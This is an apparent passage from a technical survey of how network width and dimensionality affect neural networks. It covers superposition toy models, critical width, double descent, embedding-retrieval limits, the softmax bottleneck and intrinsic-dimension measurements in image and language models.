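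The models represent more features than they have dimensions both below and above the critical width, so superposition doesn't begin there either. As in the example with one hidden number, giving a new feature the direction opposite to an existing one brings a benefit proportional to how often the new feature occurs, here once in 200 inputs. It causes errors only when both features occur together, once in 40,000 inputs. The number of features per dimension peaks around the transition and then falls as the width increases, because there are no features left to add. It is about 29 at a width of 350 and 10 at a width of 1,000.

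Extrapolating from the narrow models alone would have wrongly suggested that making them wider would help little. However, Guo and colleagues can use the statistics of the data to calculate roughly where the bend will occur, without training a network. Wider models also have more parameters here, because *W* contains *m* × *n* weights.

Real features differ greatly in how often they occur, so the team also tested frequencies that follow a power law, with the *i*-th most common feature occurring in proportion to 1/*i*^ε. The models represent common features first and rare ones last, so a more uneven distribution raises the critical width. It also lowers the loss, because common features receive more of the space and suffer less interference. The transition remains well defined only up to an exponent ε of about 1. At an exponent of 2, the lengths form a continuous range even in narrow models,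 and the features no longer fall into two groups. This is a serious restriction because word frequencies in natural language follow a power law with an exponent of about 1. If a language model's features are distributed similarly, they are at the edge of the range in which this threshold exists.

### Weak and strong superposition at the same width

Toy models of the same width can behave very differently depending on their training. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied weight decay, a common training technique that normally shrinks all weights a little at every step. With positive weight decay, the model represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions, which they call weak superposition. With negative weight decay, which pulls the length of each feature's vector towards 1, the model represents nearly all features, but with overlapping vectors,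 which they call strong superposition.

Under weak superposition, the loss is roughly proportional to the total frequency of the features the model leaves out, so how fast it falls with width depends on the data. If the *i*-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, and a model of width *m* keeps exactly the *m* most common features, the loss falls as 1/*m*^(α − 1). With α = 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 29%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

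Under strong superposition, the loss falls as 1/*m* for a wide range of frequency distributions, so doubling the width halves it. This happens because the error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions. When a space holds many more directions than dimensions, their average squared overlap cannot fall much below 1/*m*, and the trained models come close to this limit. The loss does not follow 1/*m* when frequencies fall very steeply, because the error then comes mainly from rare features that are only weakly represented. At the same width, models with stronger superposition also had a lower loss.

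Changing how a model is trained, while keeping its width constant, can move it from one loss law to the other, so width alone doesn't determine which law applies. Under the law for strong superposition, which Liu and colleagues also report for real language models, loss falls smoothly as width increases, so builders can calculate in advance how much a wider model will improve.

### A threshold in data per dimension

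Guo and colleagues gave their models unlimited data. With limited data, a threshold can appear even when the width stays the same. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) analyses a network with a fixed number of neurons. Each input is a list of *d* random numbers, and the correct answer depends on only a few directions in this *d*-dimensional space, which the network has to find from examples. The threshold applies to the number of examples divided by *d*.

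In Montanari and Wang's main example, the answer is the square of the input's position along one hidden direction. The best known efficient method for this problem needs at least 0.5 examples per dimension, and researchers conjecture that no efficient method can succeed with fewer. Montanari and Wang predict that a single neuron with ordinary training from a random start needs about 6.0 examples per dimension, or 6,000 for inputs of 1,000 numbers and 24,000 for inputs of 4,000. They tested four input sizes in this range, with 60 runs at each setting, and the success rates agreed well with the prediction. With the best known starting point instead, the same neuron needed only about a fifth as many examples.

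A number and its negative have the same square, so at a random starting point the examples do not push the neuron towards the hidden direction. Training first reduces the error in other ways. After that, progress depends on the curvature of the error landscape, which develops a downhill path towards the hidden direction only if there are enough examples per dimension. This can make learning look sudden. In a run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the error on the training examples fell while the error on new examples stayed close to its starting value. Much later the neuron aligned with the hidden direction and the gap between the two errors closed, an effect researchers call grokking.

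Montanari and Wang prove where the downhill path appears in the early phase of training. Their argument that the path then leads the network to the solution is heuristic, but their simulations support it.

"Dimension" here means input size, and a larger input makes the task harder. With 10,000 examples, the neuron should succeed with inputs of 1,000 numbers and fail with inputs of 2,000. An abrupt improvement in a larger system may therefore come from more data per dimension rather than from wider layers.

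### Features that researchers choose in advance

The formula for the critical width is hard to apply to AlphaGo because the features of a trained network are usually unknown. By the formula, a width of 256 would be just enough for 10,000 features if about 48 of them were active at a time, but these feature counts are invented. The formula also assumes that each feature has a single direction, which may not be true of everything that a Go network represents.

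The main experiments also use features that are independent of one another, unlike real ones. In Go, a group of stones that is short of empty neighbouring points is often also under attack. Elhage and colleagues tested a few small models with features that always occurred together. The models gave such features perpendicular directions when there was enough room, placed them side by side when there was less, and merged two features into one representing their sum when there was less still. A network that is too narrow may thus keep a blurred version of two related concepts instead of losing one of them, and a count of represented features would not show this well.

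Guo and colleagues tested a simple kind of correlation, in which some inputs contain many active features and others few. The transition still occurred, but at larger widths. They expect different behaviour when the correlation is very strong. If all the features always occurred together and with the same strength, a single dimension would be enough to represent them all.

### Computing with features in superposition

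The toy model's most important limitation is that it only copies its input, while a Go network has to compute new facts from its input. To recognise a captured group, for example, a Go network has to combine facts about several points with a logical AND.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small trained networks can compute in superposition. They trained networks with 40 neurons to return the absolute values of 100 features, each between −1 and 1. The simple method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron was used for a single feature. As features became rarer, some neurons handled several, and when each feature was active in only one input in a thousand, all of them did. The results were approximate but useful.

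In the theoretical paper *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a network that computes the AND of every pair among *m* features with only about *m*^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Eight times as many features, which form about 64 times as many pairs, therefore need only about four times as many neurons. The method works only if few features are active at once. Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that correct them. With these layers, a deep network of width *d* can emulate a sparse logical circuit whose width is about *d*^1.5.

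Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network with *N* neurons can compute at most *N*²/log *N* features, up to a constant factor. Such limits come from counting tasks. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, with a different setting of its weights for each order. There are about 4 × 10^2567 orders, and specifying one takes about 8,500 bits, so the weights must be able to hold at least that much information. A fully connected layer with *N* inputs and *N* outputs has *N*² weights, which is why the limit is roughly quadratic. Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to this limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that these networks apply a threshold after each stage, which removes small errors before they build up.

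The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width, but doubling the number of neurons can at most roughly quadruple the number of features that a network computes. The exponential growth therefore applies to what a layer can store, and is much less informative about what a network can do with it. Shi and colleagues note that the proofs of this gap between storage and computation cover particular families of yes-or-no tasks and networks with a fixed number of layers.

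Adler and Shavit's limit does show that larger networks can do something strictly new, because networks below a certain size provably cannot do certain tasks. But the required size grows smoothly with the task, so there is no special width at which networks in general become able to compute in this way. The argument is also as much about weights as neurons, and Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes. If so, wider layers help with computation largely because they contain more weights.

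All these designs show what some setting of the weights can achieve, but training may not find that setting. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates how many features a layer can store while still computing ANDs of them correctly. For a layer much wider than the number of active features, this capacity grows exponentially with the ratio of width to active features. But much can also depend on a single number, the bias. If the bias is at the midpoint instead of its best value, the capacity falls to roughly its fourth root, so a layer that could have handled a million features handles only about 30.

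## Wide and narrow versions of full-size networks

In the toy model of superposition, the loss follows a new law once a layer is wide enough to represent every feature. Nobody can list the features of a full-size network, so researchers look for such changes indirectly. They train the same design at several widths and compare the networks' errors, answers to individual questions and layer activity.

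### What else changes with the width

A wider network also has more weights, which may be why it does better. Researchers can remove layers to keep the number of weights constant, but *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) warns that this also confounds the comparison, because earlier work found that deeper language models perform better. Researchers can instead narrow the network at a single point, such as the last layer. This isolates the effect of width at that point but reveals little about the other layers.

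These problems are more serious for claims that width matters than for claims that it doesn't. If a network four times as wide, with about sixteen times as many weights, behaves just like the narrow one, then neither the width nor the weights made much difference.

### Networks that behave alike at different widths

The effect of making a network very wide depends on how its builders scale its output. Suppose *N* neurons each contribute to an output, and training has to change that output by 1. If the network divides the sum of the contributions by √*N*, each contribution has to change by only 1/√*N*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. This change shrinks as the network gets wider. In the limit of infinite width, called the lazy limit, the features stay as they were at the random start, and training only adjusts how the network combines them.

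If the network divides the sum by *N* instead, the contributions have to change by 1 on average to change the output by 1, whatever the width. If the learning rates are scaled to match, even an infinitely wide network then learns features. The "maximal update parameterization" extends this idea to deep networks.

With the first kind of scaling, a narrow network that learns features could therefore lose this ability as it gets wider. That would be a qualitative change for the worse, since feature learning is one of the main reasons deep networks outperform methods with fixed features.

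Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues used the second kind of scaling in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They trained image networks and language models at many widths, mostly on data they had not seen before. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, networks with 128 or more channels had almost the same loss throughout training. The same was true from about 512 channels on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, and from a width of about 4,000 for language models on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

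Networks with similar losses can still solve the task in different ways, so Vyas and colleagues also compared individual answers. As width grew, the networks gave increasingly similar scores to the correct answer for the same test image or missing word. Their internal representations also converged, as measured by which inputs a layer represents similarly. The language models' attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, converged as well.

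This is strong evidence against a sudden change, at least within the range of widths where the networks agree. That range depends on the task. AlphaGo Zero's 256 channels would be well within it for CIFAR-5m but below it for ImageNet, and the study did not include Go.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then gradually fell behind. Part of the gap came from the random starting weights, which have a larger effect in narrow networks. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed that part of the gap, but the average was still worse than a single wide network. Each network added to the average also adds weights, so this suggests that width helps in some way beyond increasing the number of weights.

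The agreement was weaker when the networks were trained on the same examples many times. Their errors on those examples still differed at large widths, although the differences on new images shrank towards zero.

Liu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in published language models. They collected the losses of four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), whose members range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted them with

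*L* = *C*/*m*^α + *L*₀,

where *m* is the width and *L*₀ is the loss that remains at any width, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. The best fit was α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss above *L*₀. The overlaps between the directions for different tokens (words or parts of words) also shrank roughly as the toy model with strong superposition predicts. A single smooth formula thus describes models of very different sizes.

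However, these models become deeper as they become wider. For another family, Chinchilla, Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters grows with width as *m*^2.52. Doubling the width therefore comes with about 5.7 times as many parameters, compared with about 4 times if only the width changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the loss comes from limited representations and part from limited processing across layers. If builders balance width and depth well, both parts may fall at a similar rate, and the fit cannot separate them. The result is good evidence that larger language models improve smoothly, but weaker evidence about the effect of width itself.

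### Double descent

The best-known qualitative change appears when researchers train networks of many sizes on the same examples. As network size increases, error on new examples falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin, Preetum Nakkiran and their colleagues popularized this pattern as double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit every training example.

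*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) shows the pattern in image networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 20% of the labels corrupted. Each network went through the training set 4,000 times. At the width where the networks first fitted every label, including the wrong ones, their outputs changed sharply around the training images. Wider networks also fitted every label, but their outputs changed more gradually.

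A small example shows why the threshold causes trouble. Suppose a network describes each photograph with two numbers, and training only chooses how to weight them. One photograph is (1, 0) and another is (1, 0.1). The right answer for both is 1, but the second is mislabelled 1.2. The only weights that fit both labels are 1 and 2, so a new photograph described by (1, 1) gets the answer 3.

With a third number, which is 0 for the first photograph and 1 for the second, many sets of weights fit. Standard training of such a model tends to find the smallest, which are about 1, 0.02 and 0.2. If the new photograph's third number is between −1 and 1, the model's answer for it is now between 0.82 and 1.22. The extra dimension lets the model fit the mistake without large weights that distort its other answers.

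Mathematicians can analyse a simplified network that computes *N* fixed random features and learns only how to combine them. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, with *n* training examples, this network's error on new examples peaks at *N* = *n* and is lowest when *N* is much larger. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) objects that theories of this kind don't adequately capture what happens in ordinary networks. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the theory incomplete, but describes the threshold as a transition between different kinds of solution. Below the threshold, no setting of the weights fits all the examples, while many settings do once a network is well above it.

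This is a real threshold change, but it depends on the data as much as on the network. In the simplified model, adding examples at a fixed width also produces a peak when their number reaches the number of features. The threshold therefore moves with the size of the dataset, like the critical dimension in Cover's count of labellings. Double descent can also appear as training progresses, with the width and the data fixed. Vyas and colleagues saw this in networks trained on 50,000 images with half of the labels corrupted.

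Double descent also mainly concerns how a network fits a limited training set with some wrong labels. A wider network handles such data better, but it need not represent any concept that a narrower one lacks. AlphaGo Zero kept generating new games as it trained, so it had no fixed set of positions to fit exactly.

### The block structure of very wide networks

Width can also change the representations inside a network. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) compares the representations in different layers of image networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In networks that were very wide or very deep relative to the amount of training data, Nguyen and colleagues found long runs of layers with nearly the same representation. These runs appear as large blocks in a chart of the similarity between every pair of layers.

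In these layers, the activations vary mostly along one direction, and each layer passes this direction to the next. The extra width did produce a distinctive structure, but one with less variety than the width allows. This is nearly the opposite of what the claim about high-dimensional representations predicts.

The block structure also differed from one trained network to the next, although networks with different random starts and designs shared many of their other features. If the block represented a concept that only large networks can learn, separately trained large networks should have learned the same one. Extra depth produced the blocks too, so they are not specific to width. Wide and deep networks still differed in which images and classes they got right, even when their overall accuracy was similar.

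### Outputs that too few dimensions rule out

The clearest examples of what a narrow layer cannot do come from systems that compare lists of numbers. Many search engines turn each document and each query into an embedding, a list of *d* numbers. The engine scores a document for a query by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results.

These scores form a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. If *d* is 1, every row is a multiple of the same list, so a query can only put the documents in one order or its reverse. With *d* dimensions, every row is a weighted sum of the same *d* lists, one for each position in the embedding. The table therefore has rank at most *d*, however the model is trained.

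This can make some search results impossible. Suppose that *d* is 2 and all embeddings have the same length, so that four documents lie on a circle. A query's two best matches are then always neighbours on the circle, so two of the six possible pairs, those of opposite documents, can never be the top two results.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many dimensions a system needs to be able to return every possible set of *k* documents out of *n*. They required every relevant document to beat every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, and all embeddings to have length 1. Queries with different correct results must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)^*d* times that of a small ball. There is therefore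 room for at most that many queries:

C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*.

With γ = 0.1, being able to return any set of ten documents from a million takes at least 52 dimensions, and from ten billion at least 90. Increasing the number of documents by a factor of ten thousand less than doubles this minimum.

If the winning margin can be arbitrarily small, the required dimension does not depend on the number of documents at all. To make every pair of documents retrievable, we can give each document a different whole number *t* and store it as (1, *t*, *t*², *t*³, *t*⁴). For the query that should return documents *a* and *b*, we use the score

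½ − (*t* − *a*)²(*t* − *b*)².

This expression equals ½ for *a* and *b* and is negative for every other document. Multiplying it out gives a weighted sum of the five stored numbers, so the five weights can serve as the query.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for queries with *k* relevant documents each. If relevant documents must score above zero and the others below, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are always enough, and they are necessary once there are more than 3*k* documents. When *k* is 2, a fifth dimension therefore makes something strictly new possible. Five dimensions can separate every pair of documents from the rest of a million, while four cannot do so even for seven documents.

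However, so few dimensions work only if the embeddings are very precise. With a thousand documents and embeddings of length 1, the guaranteed margin in five dimensions is only about 4 × 10^−14, so a tiny disturbance could change the results. More dimensions allow larger margins, up to a limit of about 1/(2√*k*) for sets of *k* documents. A number of dimensions proportional to *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is enough to come close to that limit. The formula for the toy model's critical width has the same form, with active features in place of relevant documents. For *k* = 100, the largest possible margin is about 0.05, so no number of dimensions could provide the 0.1 that Weller and colleagues used in their examples.

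Weller and colleagues also tested the limit directly, without a language model. They let an optimiser adjust the query and document embeddings freely, and added documents until it could no longer make every pair of documents retrievable. The maximum number of documents grew roughly with the cube of the embedding dimension. Extrapolating from this gives a limit of about 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions and about 250 million at 4,096.

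Bangachev and colleagues repeated this experiment with a different training objective, the sigmoid loss, and succeeded with close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Most of the apparent need for more dimensions therefore came from the way Weller and colleagues trained the embeddings. Both experiments used freely adjustable embeddings, and a system that has to compute embeddings from text may need more dimensions.

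Weller and colleagues tested real systems with LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Its 1,000 queries ask who likes a particular thing, and each has two correct answers. The top 100 results from the best embedding models included fewer than 20% of the correct documents. In an easier version with 46 documents, the top two results from the model E5-Mistral included 29.5% of the correct documents with its full embeddings of 4,096 numbers, 24.5% when the researchers cut the embeddings to 1,024 numbers, and 7.9% when they cut them to 32. BM25, an old keyword-matching method, reached 97.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all the documents and queries together, answered every query correctly.

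These failures don't show that the embeddings had too few dimensions. In the experiment with free embeddings, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. A model trained on LIMIT's own test queries placed 98.4% of the correct documents in its top ten with 32 dimensions. When trained instead on similar queries about other things, it placed only 2.8% there with 1,024 dimensions. The model had enough dimensions to represent the answers but had not learned a general way to find them. The improvement with longer embeddings is also hard to interpret, because shortening an embedding can damage it if the model was not trained for that.

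Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, avoided this problem by training each model separately for each embedding length. They used 13 text encoders, with 4 million to a billion parameters, and measured how well each distinguished a relevant passage from 256 random ones. For tasks similar to the training data, the loss fell smoothly as the embeddings got longer, then levelled off. The formula fitted to one 41-million-parameter encoder gives a loss of about 1.28 with 32 dimensions, 0.38 with 256 and 0.35 with 1,024. On legal questions and searches for research papers, the trend was less regular, and some models got worse with very long embeddings.

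Doubling an encoder's depth helped more than giving it very long embeddings. An encoder with eight layers and 256-dimensional embeddings did better than one with four layers and 8,192-dimensional embeddings. Both had layers of width 512.

Some of the levelling off occurs because each system produces its embedding by applying a linear layer to the encoder's average hidden state. If that state has 512 numbers, the embedding can vary along at most 512 directions, even if it has 8,192 numbers. Widening the embedding beyond the encoder's width therefore adds no new directions. This makes the improvement between 32 and 256 dimensions the most useful evidence here about width, and that improvement is steep but shows no sudden jump.

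### The last layer of a language model

Language models have the same kind of limit, called the softmax bottleneck. The model's final layer produces *D* numbers for each piece of text. For each token in the vocabulary, the output head multiplies these numbers by *D* weights and adds the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into next-token probabilities. The vocabulary often has tens of thousands of tokens, while *D* is usually a few hundred or a few thousand. The table of scores for all texts and tokens has rank at most *D*, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most *D* + 1. If the true log-probabilities form a table of higher rank than that, the model cannot reproduce them exactly.

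This problem does not arise in Go, because a policy network has to score at most 362 moves, including a pass, while a layer of AlphaGo Zero computes 92,416 numbers for the whole board.

Even for language, the limit is weaker than it seems. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. If the tokens are points on a circle, the model's two numbers define an arrow from the center that can point at any one of them, and a longer arrow makes that token more probable. But two dimensions are not enough to produce every possible set of probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

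Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, looked for practical effects in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Models with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. At the end, the smaller models' loss was about 8% higher than predicted by a formula based on larger models. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from a peak of 79.6% to 73.4%. The decline coincided with an abrupt change in the final layer, whose representations of different texts became much more alike.

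Small Pythia models also have fewer parameters, so this decline alone doesn't prove that width was the cause. Godey and colleagues therefore froze several trained language models and trained new output heads with a restricted rank. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. They also counted which tokens follow each sequence of four tokens in several text collections. Approximating a table of these counts with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but making the error negligible took 10,000 to 15,000. This pattern suggests that accuracy falls gradually as width decreases, with no sharp threshold at 1,000 or any other width.

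Two years later, Godey and Artzi trained eight models, each with a head of a different rank, from 32 to 4,096, fixed throughout training. All the models had the same six layers, 4,096 wide. After 11 billion tokens, models with a higher rank consistently had a lower loss. The model with rank 4,096 needed only 700 million tokens to match the final loss of the model with rank 32, so it learned about 16 times as fast. The total number of parameters varied from 1.8 to 2.0 billion, but Godey and Artzi argue that this difference is too small to explain the gap.

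They attribute the gap largely to training. After each prediction, a model receives a correction for every token's score, but only *D* independent combinations of these corrections can pass back through the head to the earlier layers. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the correction signal, measured by its size, was lost at the head in several published language models.

They also tested a toy language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent the correct predictions, so a model with 576 dimensions could represent them too. But when the language had 131,072 symbols, the model failed to learn it properly at every learning rate they tried. It learned without trouble when the vocabulary was much smaller.

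*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) questions the explanation. A low-rank head restricts both the predictions a model can make and the corrections that reach its earlier layers, so the 2-billion-parameter experiment cannot show which restriction slowed learning. The study separates the two by comparing a low-rank head with an intervention that restricts only the corrections. It confirms that the head strongly compresses the corrections, but concludes that this does not establish any harm to training. The part of the corrections that doesn't reach the earlier layers still trains the head itself.

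## Measurements of how many dimensions trained networks use

A trained network may use far fewer dimensions than its width allows. To measure how many it uses, researchers feed it many inputs and record a layer's representation of each one. These representations form a cloud of points, and the two common ways to count the cloud's dimensions can give results that differ by a factor of ten for the same layer.

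### Directions of variation

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The variances along these directions, written λ, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. The participation ratio combines them into a single count:

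(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If three directions each have a variance of 4 and the others have none, the participation ratio is 12² / 48 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 12² / 102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) compares the ratio with the rank, which counts every direction with any variance. A tiny variance in a fourth direction would raise the rank from 3 to 4 but would hardly change the participation ratio. But if the ratio is 50, the 50 directions with the most variance typically account for only 70–80% of the total.

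Guo and colleagues applied the same formula to the lengths of the feature directions in the toy model of superposition, so it counted features. When five equal features form a pentagon in a two-dimensional layer, their calculation gives 5, while the participation ratio of the layer's activations cannot exceed 2.

Small samples make the participation ratio too low. For inputs and neurons drawn at random from much larger sets, Chun and colleagues derive the approximate rule

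1/measured ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/true,

where *P* is the number of inputs and *Q* the number of neurons. Suppose the true value is 200 and *Q* is so large that its term hardly matters. With 100 inputs the measured value is about 67, and with 1,000 it is about 167. Chun and colleagues designed a corrected estimate and tried it on the language model Llama 3, using sentences in nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula gave values that were much too low, although it still showed the dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling.

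Noise has the opposite effect. If data in a 1,000-dimensional space has a variance of 1 in ten directions and none in the rest, its participation ratio is 10. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 in every direction raises the ratio to about 39. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), this can distort comparisons between models. Each point in that study was a token's average representation over many contexts, and the averages were noisier for tokens whose representation depended more on context. Better models tend to have more of this context-dependent variation, so noise can make them look higher-dimensional. The amount of variation differed by a factor of 700 between the models in the study, which removed the bias by comparing two separate halves of the contexts.

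### Nearest neighbours

The participation ratio does not account for curvature in a cloud of points. Points spread evenly around a circle vary equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2, but a single number, the angle, is enough to locate each one. The number of coordinates needed to locate each point is the cloud's intrinsic dimension.

A method called TwoNN estimates it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Suppose the second-nearest neighbour is 1 cm away. If the points are about equally dense nearby, the nearest one could be anywhere within that distance. In *d* dimensions, a ball of half the radius has 1/2^*d* of the volume. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a curve, a quarter of those on a surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. In general, the chance that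 the ratio of the two distances exceeds μ is 1/μ^*d*, and the best-fitting dimension for *N* points is

*d* = *N* / Σ ln μ.

Three points with ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 would give an estimated dimension of 3/1.28, or about 2.3, but a real measurement needs hundreds or thousands of points.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the dimension is high. In 100 dimensions, half the points have a second-nearest neighbour less than 0.7% farther away than the nearest, so the method relies on tiny differences. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) reports that the estimate tends to be too low above about 20 dimensions. Noise can make it too high, because it scatters nearby points in every direction.

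Ansuini and colleagues compared both counts in the last hidden layer of the image network VGG-16, where each image is represented by 4,096 numbers. About 200 directions covered 90% of the variance, but the intrinsic dimension was only about 18. They then generated an artificial cloud of points with the same covariance but no curved structure, and its estimated intrinsic dimension was far higher. The network's representations therefore seem to lie on a low-dimensional surface that bends through many directions.

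A layer with only 18 numbers might still not work as well, because a later layer that reads its input through weighted sums may depend on how the surface bends through the other directions. A layer with a low intrinsic dimension can also represent many concepts. For example, ten coordinates with two values each can distinguish 1,024 categories.

### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In most of them, the intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and then fell steadily. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at about 100–120 between a fifth and two fifths of the way through. In the last hidden layer, it was 12 to 25. Networks with lower values there tended to make fewer errors on new images (the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94).

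ResNet-152's last hidden layer is four times as wide as ResNet-18's, yet its activations had a lower intrinsic dimension, and ResNet-152 was more accurate. The two networks also differ greatly in depth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

Two controls suggest that the fall in later layers comes from learning general patterns. In an untrained VGG-16, the intrinsic dimension hardly changed from layer to layer. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, it grew in the later layers. That network could fit the labels only by memorising individual images, so it had to separate images of the same digit that had different labels.

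The rise in the early layers is harder to interpret. In an ordinary image network, each layer computes its output from the layer before, so no layer can add an independent way for the images to vary. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) notes that the measured rise conflicts with a 2022 theoretical result that the rank of the representations never increases with depth.

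One explanation is that the early layers reveal variation already in the images. If photographs differ enormously in brightness, they form a long, thin cloud that looks almost one-dimensional at the distances between neighbouring points. Ansuini and colleagues tested this by adding a random amount of brightness to each image of a handwritten digit. The measured dimension of the images fell from about 13 to 3. A network trained on them still classified about 98% of them correctly, and the dimension now rose and then fell across its layers, which it had not done with the original images. The network had apparently discarded the differences in brightness, so the measurement could pick up the other differences again.

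*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) also treats such rises as a possible artefact of measurement. Intrinsic dimension fell steadily with depth in its networks, which learned from artificial data. The early peak is therefore weak evidence that networks create new dimensions to solve a task.

### The abstraction phase in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a more interesting peak. They studied five language models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers of width 4,096. They fed the models 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text, and recorded each layer's representation of the last token. To estimate dimension, they used a refinement of TwoNN that is less sensitive to noise because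 it compares more distant neighbours.

The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens and peaked in the middle of every model. In four models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak appeared near the end, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo.

In a language model the rise can be real, because the layers also move information between tokens. At the start, the last token's representation reflects little more than that token. Later layers can add information from the other 19 tokens, so the representation can vary in more ways.

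Several tests link the peak to language processing. When the team shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low across the layers. Untrained models had no peak. The peak grew during training in Pythia, whose developers published versions from different stages of training. The layers in the peak grouped passages differently from the input layer, but similarly to the peak layers of other models.

Cheng and colleagues then trained probes to detect properties of a sentence, using small nonlinear networks, which are more flexible than linear probes. From about the start of the peak, the probes became much worse at recovering the sentence's length. They also became worse at detecting whether it contained certain words, though this ability partly recovered in later layers. Meanwhile, they reached or came close to their best performance at detecting swapped words, a word that made no sense in context,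 and clauses in an implausible order. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also reached nearly their full accuracy within the peak.

This is good evidence that the peak coincides with a change in what the model represents. But accuracy on most of these tasks stayed high in later layers, where the dimension had fallen again. Keeping this information evidently did not require the higher dimension, although extracting it may have.

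Cheng and colleagues call the change a phase transition, but it happens from one layer to the next in models that all have the same width, so it does not show that a wider model would gain a new ability. Better predictions of the next token went with an earlier peak (the correlation between the peak's starting point and prediction error was 0.65). They also went with a higher peak, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). Both correlations come from 15 combinations of model and text collection, which include only five independently trained models.

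A follow-up, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024), found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension also tended to better predict people's brain responses to language. As training continued, the early phase of processing, in which the model builds up this higher-dimensional representation, took up fewer layers.

### When more dimensions help

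The image networks that performed better tended to use fewer dimensions, but the language-model results are weak evidence of the opposite pattern. Research on the brain offers some reasons why more dimensions could help.

More dimensions can help a network learn from a few examples. Suppose a network sees one photograph of each of two new bird species and assigns a third photograph to the species whose example is closer. Each photograph differs from the average for its species because of pose, lighting and so on. Two photographs of the same species will be unusually close together if they differ from the average in similar ways, and unusually far apart if they differ in opposite ways. These chance similarities and differences cause errors. If the differences from the average point in random directions in *D* dimensions, their typical overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*D*, so the errors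 become rarer as *D* grows.

In 2022, Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky built a theory of few-shot learning on this kind of geometry, measuring *D* by the participation ratio. A higher *D* reduces errors if everything else stays the same. Errors also fall if the photographs of each species are closer together or the two species are further apart, and these changes may come with a lower *D*. This may be why Cheng and colleagues cite the work in support of high dimension, while Chun and colleagues list it among studies in which dimension tends to fall in later stages of processing.

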